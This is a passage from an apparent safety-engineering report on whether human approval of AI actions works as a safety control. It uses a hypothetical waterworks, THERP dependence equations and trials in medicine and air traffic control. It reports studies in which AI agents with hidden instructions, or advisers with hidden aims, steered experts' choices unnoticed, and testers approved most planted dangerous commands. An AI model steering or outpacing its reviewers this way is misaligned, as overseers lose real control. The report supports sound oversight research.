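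They found that user review contributed to 105 reports, or 36%. The AI model contributed to 168 and the program around it to 218, with many reports counted under more than one cause. The 105 fall into two categories:

- **Automatic approval (80 reports).** The user had turned on a mode that approves every action without asking.
- **Uninformative approval (31 reports).** The request displayed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is inside the script.

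Six reports belong to both categories. In terms of the waterworks argument, automatic approval is a failure of coverage and uninformative approval is a failure of information. Neither is strictly a failure of detection, in which a person sees a clear request and approves it anyway. More attentive reviewers would not have helped in most of these cases, because no request reached them.

The bug reports don't show that people rarely approve a clearly dangerous request. Someone reporting a bug has more reason to describe what the product did wrong than to admit clicking without reading. We also can't calculate a catch rate from the reports, because a user who refuses a bad command has no damage to report.

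Among the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks where the outcome was known, 40% involved something that nobody could recover, such as personal files without a backup. In another 31%, recovery was easy. Users usually noticed the harm immediately, but by then it was too late to refuse the action.

### More output than anyone can read

Some reviewers could not read everything their agents produce, however much time they set aside. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical staff would need about half their working week to read all their agents' output. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) relays the weekly figures for individual teams: 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week,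 and an engineer who read for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of the output.

The 424-hour estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is reasonable for ordinary prose but optimistic for checking code. A reviewer can judge one command without reading everything the agent writes, so the estimate doesn't prove that approval is hopeless. But a safety case can't assume that engineers like these know everything their agents have been doing when they approve an action. Someone has to choose what the reviewer will see, and the safety case needs evidence to support that choice.

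Reviewers also face pressure to hurry because agents are waiting for them. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for human input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in the company's Claude sessions. A reviewer who spends four minutes on a command can see the agents sitting idle. An Anthropic engineer whom Hochstein quotes compared the agents to children for whom opening a juice box is as urgent as a bleeding finger. If trivial and serious requests arrive with the same urgency, the reviewer has to tell them apart without help, dozens of times a day.

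### What remains of the detection premise

None of this evidence comes from a waterworks, so it can't directly refute the claim that operators there refuse at least 99% of dangerous proposals. But it strongly undermines the usual argument for that claim, which is that a competent person sees each request and would surely notice something dangerous. Anthropic's testers were professionals, and they let through 86.4% of the commands, which were clearly dangerous.

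Swain and Guttmann excluded supervisors with a similar miss rate from their calculations. It makes sense to exclude an untested approval step by default too, because it may do some good, but not enough to include.

The works' safety case shouldn't use the 13.6% as an estimate either. An operator has training, is accountable for the result, and drinks the water. Comparing a predicted fluoride level with a written limit is also much easier than working out what a line of code will do. The testers did so badly after 50 requests, but an operator at the works gets about 18 in a shift and takes nearly three shifts to reach that number. It is unknown whether a night's sleep restores attention to this kind of task. Anthropic has said that its automated screen was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, which suggests that it doesn't expect every reviewer to perform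 like the average tester.

Other differences suggest that operators at the works would be less likely than the testers to stop a dangerous command. The testers met one within a single session, whereas an operator may go months without seeing one. Operators also have years rather than hours to grow complacent, and even experts can become complacent. A real error by the AI system will probably look more plausible than a planted command, especially if it results from a wrong instrument reading that also appears on the operator's display.

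The works can't use these experiments to estimate how often its own operators would stop a dangerous action, but they are still a warning that operators may often miss one. The catch rates in the two experiments were 13.6% and 59.6%, and even the public post, the action that Yan's participants refused most often, was approved 21% of the time. Operators would have to approve dangerous actions about half as often as that to justify the factor of ten that LOPA allows for alarms, and about a twentieth as often to meet the works' own target. Operators with a clear display and a written limit might meet the first standard. The works would have to show this with its own staff, and separately for each kind of dangerous proposal, since people who reliably refuse a huge dose may still approve a request to switch off an alarm.

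## Does the reviewer judge independently of the AI system?

The hypothetical waterworks multiplied the gateway's 1% miss rate by the operators' 10% to show that it met its target. If the dangerous changes that get past the gateway are also harder for operators to catch, more will get past both than this calculation predicts, even if both miss rates are correct.

### When miss rates multiply

Two checks are independent if a failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate failure rates, as Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, set out for human errors in nuclear plants. Without independence, the rule for the works is:

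joint miss rate = gateway's miss rate × operators' miss rate on what the gateway missed

An ordinary trial with planted tests doesn't measure the last term. Suppose staff plant 1,000 dangerous changes, of which the gateway would miss 10. Operators who miss all 10, plus 90 of the other 990, have a miss rate of 10%, the rate used in the calculation above. But they catch nothing that the gateway misses, so 10 changes in 1,000 get through with or without them. To measure the last term, staff would have to plant changes that they know the gateway misses and count those results separately.

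### THERP's equations for dependence

THERP, the nuclear industry's method for estimating human error, accounts for this by raising the failure probability of the later task. The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence, based on how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. In the table, N is the share of dangerous proposals the operators would miss if they judged independently of the gateway. The last column uses the earlier figures of 10 dangerous proposals a year and a gateway that misses 1% of them.

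| Dependence | Chance that operators miss what the gateway missed | Result for N = 0.1 | Years between overdoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 69 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.229 | 44 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 18 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five THERP equations are versions of one formula, a + (1 − a) × N, where a, the degree of dependence, is 0, 0.05, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The value a can be read as the share of cases in which the operator is bound to fail along with the gateway. In the rest, the operator fails at the usual rate, N.

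This limits what better operators can achieve. At high dependence, cutting N from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the operators' miss rate only from 55% to 50.5%. To improve on that, the works has to reduce a, for instance by giving operators a flow meter that the gateway doesn't use.

Yang and Park write that Swain and Guttmann, who developed THERP, gave no documented technical reason for the values of a and recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

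Yang and Park made a first attempt at revision in July 2026, using records of students raising a simulated nuclear plant's power from 2% to 50%. (Professional operators made too few errors on the simulator to be useful.) For pairs of steps in the procedure, they counted how often a student who failed the earlier step also failed the later one, then solved the formula for a. In their eight example pairs, a ranged from 20% to 100%, so even the lowest was above THERP's "moderate" value.

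The works shouldn't replace THERP's values with these. Each estimate depends on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the examples leave out pairs of steps that never failed together. Yang and Park also assumed that, without dependence, a student would fail any step only 0.1% of the time. The students failed some steps about a third of the time, so the estimates count ordinary inexperience as dependence. For one pair, the published estimate of 53% falls to about 30% if N is the students' overall failure rate on the later step. Yang and Park call their analysis preliminary and list the assumed 0.1% among its limitations. The same student performed both steps in each pair, whereas the works needs to know about dependence between a person and a program.

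Herberger and Boring object that THERP's equations can give mathematically impossible results. If one event has a probability of 0.7 and another 0.04, both can happen at most 4% of the time, but THERP's equation for complete dependence gives 70%. They also point out that THERP leaves out negative dependence, in which one failure makes another less likely. For example, an operator who has failed to start one pump may take more care with the next. At the works, negative dependence would mean that operators are especially good at catching what the gateway misses. This could happen if the gateway only does arithmetic while the operators know which instruments are under repair.

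### How much the checks overlapped in Anthropic's study

We can directly estimate the dependence between human and automated decisions from Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, because the testers and the automated screen reviewed the same commands. Anthropic reports that the screen blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only six that the screen allowed. We calculated the other counts in the table by subtraction.

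| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Screen allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, but only 5.2% of the 116 that the screen missed. If the checks had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of those 116, and 9.5% of all commands would have got past both checks. In fact, adding the human check cut misses only from 11.0% to 10.4% of all commands.

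Dependence explains only part of this poor result. Testers refused so few commands that full independence would have lowered misses by only 1.5 percentage points.

With only six refusals, the size of any dependence is also very uncertain. Some dependence is likely, because independent checks would produce six or fewer refusals less than 1% of the time. But the true refusal rate for commands that the screen misses could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. In Yang and Park's formula, the observed counts give a value of a of about 62%, between high and complete dependence, but values from about 20% to 86% are also plausible.

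Testers in the study saw the planted commands whether or not the screen would have blocked them. If the two checks ran in series, the screen would remove most dangerous commands first, and reviewers would know that software had already passed each request they saw. The research on rare targets and complacency suggests that both changes would lower the catch rate. However, if the screen also approved routine commands by itself, reviewers would see fewer requests and might read them more carefully.

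Tester fatigue can't explain the overlap, because the screen blocked the same share of commands no matter how long the session had lasted. More likely, some commands look harmless to both people and software.

Such hard cases make the two checks' errors dependent even if neither check influences the other. Suppose half of the dangerous proposals at the works are obvious, such as a tenfold increase in the feed, and half are subtle, such as a modest increase based on an old flow reading. The gateway and the operators each miss 1% of the obvious ones and 19% of the subtle ones, so each misses 10% overall. Multiplying the overall rates predicts that 1% of dangerous proposals will get past both checks. The true figure is 1.8%, because almost all the proposals the gateway misses are subtle, and the operators are also more likely to miss those.

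### When the agent takes a side

In most approval steps, the AI system also influences the reviewer directly, often by writing the summary that the reviewer reads. At the works, the summary might be "flow has recovered since this morning, so raise the feed to 700 grams an hour". If the flow meter is stuck, the summary still sounds sensible, and an operator who judges the summary without checking the plant will repeat the system's mistake. The system may also frame the options, and an operator who has to choose between 700 and 750 grams may never consider leaving the feed alone.

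Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this kind of influence. The full paper (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*) reports that 50 professionals who estimate cause and effect from data each worked with a coding agent to study an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended whether to extend the programme to all farms or end it.

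Participants faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost, and could give every farm equal weight or give more weight to farms that produced more. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the list of decisions. For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Participants didn't know this. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its side honestly, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick.

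On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. In 77% of decisions, however, the agent declared its side before participants had stated a view. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

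The agent's side had less direct effect on the final recommendation, moving it by 17 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's sides on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This makes sense because the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and the choice of measure helps determine whether the estimate reaches that threshold. The prediction comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their plan for the main tests in advance, although 17 participants had started by then.

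When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. They don't seem to have been hiding anything. They mostly remembered their decisions correctly, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. KIberblick adds that none of them suspected the agent had a preset position, and that those who always followed the agent were as confident as everyone else.

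A reviewer's stated reasons are poor evidence of independent judgement. If the works made operators type a reason for each approval, many might copy the AI system's own explanation. The record would look well reasoned, but an auditor could not tell whether anyone had thought about the dose.

Hiring more experienced reviewers may not help. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the agent's influence on people did not reliably vary with their research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. But the trial had 50 participants and could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants also knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. An operator who has run the same plant for a decade may be harder to sway.

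The trial may also exaggerate the effect because its designers told the agent to take a side. But when the researchers ran an agent without such instructions, it wasn't neutral either, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs. IT之家 reports their warning that many teams using the same model could reach a false consensus. For the same reason, if two supervisors consult the same model before confirming a decision, a plant shouldn't count them as two independent checks.

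### Choices without a wrong answer

The 86% measures deference, not a miss rate, because every option in the trial was defensible and following the agent was never an error. A participant with no strong preference might reasonably accept a sound argument. Herdağdelen and colleagues explain that research on overreliance usually needs a right answer, because otherwise nobody can say whether a person relied on the machine too much. The waterworks therefore can't use the trial's results to estimate how often operators would approve a dose that is plainly over the limit.

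In the same research, the agent improved the parts of the work where mistakes were possible. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. A manager who looked only at error rates would be right to welcome the agent, but would not notice that it was also making the judgement calls.

Judgement calls can affect safety even if neither option is wrong. Suppose the AI system at the works proposes that the fluoride alarm respond to a ten-minute average instead of single readings. Averages give fewer false alarms but later warnings, so an engineer could defend either option. If the operator agrees because the system made a good case for averages, the works will get later warnings from then on. A planted test wouldn't record a miss, because the operator approved a reasonable proposal. The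 safety case should list decisions like this one and shouldn't treat the operator's approval as a second opinion on them.

People also follow AI advice when another option is better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. The researchers designed one of the four options in each decision to be the best. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. More than three-quarters of participants still called those advisers helpful. An agent that makes a mistake without trying to mislead anyone may have less influence.

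*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a smaller study that is closer to ordinary work. Twenty professionals took a data-science hiring test with the help of an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent had done, but finished less of it. This suggests that expertise can help when answers can be wrong, although the participants chose how much to delegate, and the more careful ones may have differed in other ways.

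### When AI helps to write the hazard analysis

Dependence can also arise before an AI system proposes anything, if engineers use AI to work out what could go wrong. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an AI-written hazard analysis narrows what engineers think of, so that they overlook hazards they would have found alone. Siddique calls this narrowing the competence shadow and attributes it to four causes. Each has an illustrative value for how much of the engineer's ability remains:

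- **Framing (0.8).** The AI's list suggests what kinds of thing count as hazards, and other kinds become harder to imagine.
- **Attention (0.3).** Engineers spend about 70% of their effort checking what the AI found, which leaves 30% for finding what it missed.
- **Self-doubt (0.7).** Engineers drop some of the hazards they find when the AI's list doesn't include them.
- **Time (0.6).** Managers see a draft appear within minutes and shorten the schedule.

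Multiplied together, these come to about 0.10. Let q be the share of hazards that the AI finds and h the share that an engineer would find alone. If the AI writes a draft and one engineer reviews it, then:

share of hazards found = q + (1 − q) × 0.10 × h

If the AI finds 65% of the hazards (q = 0.65) and the engineer would find 85% without help (h = 0.85), the engineer using the AI finds only 68%. The engineer finds fewer than 9% of the hazards that the AI missed, which corresponds to a dependence of about 90% in the THERP formula.

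Siddique compares this arrangement, which is the usual one in practice, with three others:

| Arrangement | Engineers | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 1 | 68% |
| Engineers and AI work separately, then combine their lists | 3 | 88% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI only formats and cross-references | 1 | 84% |
| Engineer does the analysis, then AI looks for gaps | 1 | 90% |

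These percentages come from a model, not an experiment. Siddique proves that the formulas follow from the model's assumptions, but says that nobody has measured the four values in safety engineering. The model also assumes that the values can be multiplied. But an engineer who stays within the AI's framing may also spend most of the time checking its list, and multiplying would then count some of the same loss twice.

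The worked examples also compare three engineers working separately with only one reviewer of the AI's draft. With three reviewers, Siddique's formula gives 73% for the AI's draft, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With one engineer working separately from the AI, the corresponding formula gives 84%, less than the 85% that the engineer finds alone. This can't be right, because adding the AI's list to the engineer's can't remove any hazards. The example breaks the limit that Herberger and Boring describe, since it makes a joint failure more likely than one of the failures by itself. Siddique also states that an AI draft with one reviewer matches an unaided engineer once the AI finds 74% of hazards, but the paper's own formula gives a threshold of about 84%.

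The general idea has some support outside safety engineering. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The analysts in Anthropic's trial rarely considered options other than the one the agent favoured, which resembles framing. However, the fall in serious flaws from 55% to 6% suggests that an analysis done with AI can be much better overall, even if the person contributes less independent thought. Siddique calls for a controlled study of engineers doing hazard analysis under each arrangement, which could settle how large the effect is.

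A more capable AI wouldn't remove the dependence. If it found 95% of hazards, its draft would easily beat an unaided engineer's, but under Siddique's values the reviewer would still find fewer than 9% of the hazards it missed. Suppose an AI drafts the works' map of every route by which the AI system can affect the dose, but leaves out a maintenance connection to the pump. Engineers who check the draft for errors may find none, because every route on it is real. The omission then leaves the gateway with no rule for the connection, so no request sent through it reaches an operator.

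Siddique points out that an assessor can't tell from a finished hazard table whether engineers thought it through or accepted an AI's draft. He recommends asking how the engineers used the AI, if at all, for each part. Engineers at the works could answer that question if they kept a dated copy of the hazard list they wrote before opening the AI's.

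## How do safety arguments in medicine and air traffic control treat the person who approves?

Safety researchers have studied AI systems that advise doctors and air traffic controllers, who decide whether to act on the advice. The early medical work provided detailed evidence about the AI system but none about the doctor who would accept or reject its advice. A later experiment partly filled that gap. The air traffic example describes the controller's job in detail but doesn't measure how often controllers catch a bad proposal.

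### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors treat it with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they have no agreed way to choose the doses. Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to recommend doses of both. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. For each four-hour block, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment.

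Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, began a safety case for one such system. They had no agreed correct dose to test against, so they used expert opinion and earlier research to define four decisions they considered obviously dangerous. They then searched 984,269 points in past patients' records for situations in which each could arise.

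| Dangerous decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which doctors had made that decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

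Doctors had made one of these dangerous decisions at 2.2% of the points. The AI Clinician recommended them slightly less often, and the difference was statistically significant for every decision except the one in the third row. The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty for each dangerous choice, which lowered its rate to 1.9%.

This study compares an AI system working alone with doctors working alone. In a hospital, a doctor would accept or reject each recommendation, but the study has no data on that step. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the system needs further testing in its clinical setting and appraisal by doctors at the bedside. The retrained system still recommended a dangerous dose about one time in 52, so a safety case would need to show how many of those doses the doctors would stop.

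In the records, doctors had left low blood pressure almost untreated more than half the time, so there is some reason for concern that a doctor who saw the AI Clinician recommend the same might well agree. But some of those decisions were probably right. Despite efforts to exclude them, the records included some dying patients whose doctors had chosen not to treat low blood pressure. Other patients may have needed unusual treatment, such as people with a brain haemorrhage whose doctors raise their blood pressure on purpose.

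### Do doctors reject dangerous advice?

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how doctors respond to dangerous advice. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses, then saw an AI recommendation and prescribed again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if it were about to be given automatically. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and two of each doctor's six were dangerous.

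Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 dangerous recommendations (margin of error 75% to 91%). Anthropic's testers did far worse, refusing 13.6% of dangerous commands. Chemical engineers allow 90% for an operator's response to an alarm, which is within the margin of error for the doctors.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, which also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Asking for help would probably have stopped the dose. But doctors had wanted help 40% of the time before they saw any recommendation, so some of them may have asked without noticing an error.

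Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If they kept to both rates with the retrained AI Clinician, which recommends a dangerous dose about 19 times in 1,000, they would stop 16 of the 19 dangerous doses and about 284 of the 981 safe ones. Around 95% of their refusals would be unnecessary, and doctors who noticed this might start to refuse less often.

The test was easier than real work in several ways. The dangerous doses were extreme, a third of the recommendations were dangerous, and nobody was in a hurry. Doctors had already chosen their own dose, and they knew the system was untested in live use. They were also deciding whether to stop a dose that would otherwise go ahead, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. People might respond differently when nothing happens without their approval. On the other hand, some of the 17% that doctors let through may reflect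 reasonable disagreement. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a pilot in which other doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe labels.

The researchers also tracked the gaze of 19 of the doctors. After a dangerous recommendation, they looked at the AI screen more than after a safe one, but they didn't look more at the system's explanations, the chart, the monitor or the patient. They seem to have compared the advice with the opinion they had already formed. This works if the first examination was thorough. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives an example in which the electronic record lacks some information about a patient's fluids, so the AI recommends more fluid, while the doctor can see that the patient already has too much. A doctor who missed this the first time would have to look at the patient again to catch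 the mistake.

Other people can also weaken the check. Each doctor had one dangerous case in which the nurse, following a script, tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop the dose then let it through.

### What manufacturers have to show about the user

Festor and colleagues based their AI Clinician work on AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. A manufacturer first identifies the hazards of the whole system and derives safety requirements from them. It then builds a safety argument over six stages, which cover the machine-learning component's scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The researchers turned the hazard of untreated low blood pressure into a requirement on the model and enforced it with the training penalty. They left field testing,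 which belongs to the deployment stage, for later.

AMLAS concerns the machine-learning component, so it covers the doctor mainly as part of the setting. England's health service published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) to add guidance specific to hospitals. Manufacturers who follow it must look for hazards in human behaviour and information flow as well as in the technology. They must also give "full consideration" to safety requirements about automation bias, situational awareness (knowing what is going on) and teamwork between people and machines. Clinicians should help describe how care works on the ward, write the requirements, and judge whether the finished product meets them in practice.

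The guidance also gives hospitals a role in the safety argument after the sale. The manufacturer and the hospital have to agree who monitors the system and who manages changes to it. If a manufacturer claims it can monitor safety without the hospital's help, the guidance calls for clear evidence.

These requirements would have shown that evidence about the AI Clinician's users was missing. But the guidance sets no minimum catch rate and specifies no test for automation bias. A manufacturer could say it had considered the problem whether it wrote a paragraph about staff training or ran an experiment like the one in the simulated ward.

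### Information, recommendations and sign-off

A manufacturer can also change what the doctor has to approve. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Shared CAIRE project, which compared six ways for clinicians to work, five of them with AI. Twenty-one clinicians each held three mock consultations about starting insulin or having a caesarean section, with actors playing the patients. Researchers wrote the AI output in advance. Depending on the case, the AI's recommendation matched clinical guidance, contradicted it or oversimplified the patient's situation.

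In one arrangement, clinicians had no AI. In others, the AI displayed relevant information, such as the risks of each type of birth, a recommendation, or both. In the remaining two, the AI talked to the patient first. In one of these, it passed the conversation and a recommendation to the clinician, who then saw the patient as usual. In the other, it agreed a treatment with the patient, and the clinician either signed it off or called the patient in.

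Clinicians generally preferred information without a recommendation. Many liked having the figures but felt that recommendations gave black-and-white answers to complicated questions. In some of the birth cases, the AI did not consider the patient's traumatic previous delivery. One clinician began to doubt her own judgement when the AI recommended a vaginal birth that clinical guidance advised against.

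These preferences don't show that information alone leads to safer decisions. Outside clinicians who read the transcripts agreed with the outcome in 73% of their reviews, but that figure combines all six arrangements. Information can also turn into a recommendation. If a hospital's protocol requires a particular treatment for every patient above a set risk score, the AI system's score in effect determines the treatment.

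The sign-off arrangement is the closest to a staged approval control, although the patient has already agreed to the plan before the clinician sees it. All the clinicians who tried it called the patient in instead of signing. There were probably about ten such consultations, since 53 of the 63 involved a patient actor and this arrangement didn't use one. The result suggests that clinicians didn't treat the sign-off as a formality, but it also means the AI saved them no appointments. A clinic that bought the system to save time would probably want clinicians to sign more often. The study can't show how many clinicians would still call patients in after several hundred good decisions.

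### Blame without control

Every clinician in the Shared CAIRE study expected to be held liable if a patient came to harm. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) had already warned about this in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. A liability sink is a person who takes the blame for harm that others helped to cause. Lawton and colleagues argue that the usual arrangement reduces the clinician to a "sense check" on the AI, with too little understanding or control of how the system reached its recommendation but legal accountability for using it.

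British law contributes to the problem. Lawton and colleagues explain that Britain's product liability rules date from the 1980s and are hard to apply to AI, so an injured patient has little chance of winning a claim against the developer. The EU has reformed its rules, but the reforms don't apply in Britain. Employers usually pay when a clinician is negligent, but *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that a lawsuit still harms the clinician personally and professionally. It adds that a developer who is never liable has little incentive to make its system safer than profit requires.

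Liability could make a reviewer less likely to refuse. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, says that a clinician may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. If rejecting the AI's advice looks harder to defend in court, a clinician may follow it while believing it is wrong. Lawton and colleagues call this "algorithmic deference". Clearer displays and more training in spotting errors wouldn't prevent it, because the clinician has already spotted the error.

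The evidence for algorithmic deference is still limited. Clinicians in the study described feeling pressure to agree with the AI, but the researchers didn't count how many followed advice they thought was wrong. Negligence claims may soon provide more evidence. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor.

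Defenders of the present arrangement reply that responsibility makes professionals careful. Participants in the pilot survey *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* said that being able to account for the use of AI was part of a professional's duty and essential for safety. Shared CAIRE offers some support for this view, since the clinicians who refused to sign off a treatment unseen also believed they would be liable for it.

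But being responsible doesn't make errors easier to find. Liability gives the reviewer more to lose, and so more reason to check, but a doctor who can't tell why the AI proposed a higher dose may worry about it for ten minutes and still have no way to judge it. Responsibility doesn't guarantee attention either, since the Tempe operator was responsible and still watched television.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because Lawton and colleagues would still hold clinicians liable. They propose that developers share the liability, and that clinicians receive enough information and training to take responsibility meaningfully. Under either view, a job description that makes someone responsible for stopping dangerous doses doesn't show how many that person will stop.

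### How an air traffic controller handles a proposal

Gaube and colleagues apply their oversight template to air traffic control. In their example, AI systems forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict each aircraft's path, warn of possible collisions and propose ways to avoid them. The controller is already directing the aircraft when a proposal arrives, so oversight is part of the controller's ordinary work rather than a separate check at the end.

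Suppose the system warns that two aircraft will come too close in eight minutes and proposes turning one of them to the right. The controller compares the prediction with other sources, such as instruments, flight strips (slips that record the details of each flight) and reports from ground staff. The controller then considers whether the proposal fits local conditions and what pilots normally do. The system's recent reliability, the controller's confidence in their own judgement and their workload also affect this assessment. The controller might notice, for example, that the right turn would solve the first conflict but create another by sending the aircraft towards a third one that is climbing.

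The controller can then:

- accept the proposal as it stands
- override it and use their own solution
- modify it, for example by choosing a smaller turn
- ask a pilot, a supervisor or ground staff to verify it
- switch off the faulty function for a time and work manually
- escalate the problem to technical support, or record it for later study.

A "refuse" button alone would be of little use here, because the aircraft would keep converging until somebody gave an instruction. The controller has to be able to recognise a bad solution and replace it with a good one.

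The organisation supports the controller in several ways. Supervisors watch the workload and can split a busy sector of airspace between controllers. The control system records every action and conversation. Software changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. Many centres also have a basic backup system that does just enough for every aircraft to land safely.

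However, Gaube and colleagues describe the controllers' work without testing it. They give no miss rate, and assume controllers will interpret the warning signs correctly because they are highly trained. But experts, including air traffic controllers, can become complacent too. Gaube and colleagues name heavy workload, and confusion between controllers and supervisors over who is responsible, as ways oversight could fail. They also mention that controllers no longer work out flight paths in their heads, yet they rely on controllers to notice when a predicted path is implausible, a skill that may fade without practice.

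### People, organisation and AI in one argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York (2025), offers a structure that can include evidence about the AI system, its users and their employer. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument balances safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness, integrates social, ethical and technical evidence, and builds on established safety practice.

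It has four linked parts, which cover ethics, the safety of the whole system, AI models trained for a single purpose (where AMLAS applies), and general-purpose AI models. Human oversight belongs in the argument about the whole system, alongside other risk controls such as backup equipment and monitoring. The AI Clinician's training penalty would therefore support the argument about the model, and the doctors' 83% catch rate would support the argument about the system, so a low rate of dangerous recommendations couldn't replace evidence about the doctors.

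The structure also makes the employer's conduct relevant. Habli and colleagues warn that people can't oversee an AI system properly if their organisation makes it unsafe to disagree with it. A hospital that questioned doctors about every rejected recommendation, but never about an accepted one, would weaken its safety case even if the software stayed the same.

Looking for the evidence that a BIG argument would need shows how differently the two fields treat the reviewer:

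| What the argument needs to show | Medicine | Air traffic control example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers notice dangerous advice | Measured in a simulation, with extreme doses | Assumed from training and experience |
| Reviewers have their own view of the situation | Doctors in the simulation examined the patient first | Described as part of the job, through instruments and contact with other staff |
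| Reviewers can act on their doubts | Doctors in the simulation could change the dose or ask for senior help | Described, with six possible responses |
| Reviewers keep checking for years | Not tested | Assumed, though logs and incident reports could reveal lapses |

Both fields could fill some of these gaps with methods already in use. A control centre could put faulty resolutions into its simulator and count how many of them controllers accept, much as the researchers did with doctors. A hospital could record every accepted and rejected recommendation, as control centres do, and look for changes over the years.

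The BIG structure doesn't specify who should do this work. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues propose diagrams that could specify it. Each diagram links people, institutions and AI systems to the decisions, actions and omissions they are responsible for. The links distinguish four kinds of responsibility: having a task, causing an outcome, being legally liable, and being morally answerable, meaning that others can fairly ask for a justification. An AI system can have a task or cause an outcome, but it can't be morally answerable.

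Engineers first diagram the tasks as planned. On a second diagram, they mark possible failures with words such as "late", "missing" or "insufficient", and trace who would end up responsible for the result. Ryan and colleagues applied this method to the Tempe crash and showed how failures by the company and its software had increased the burden on the operator.

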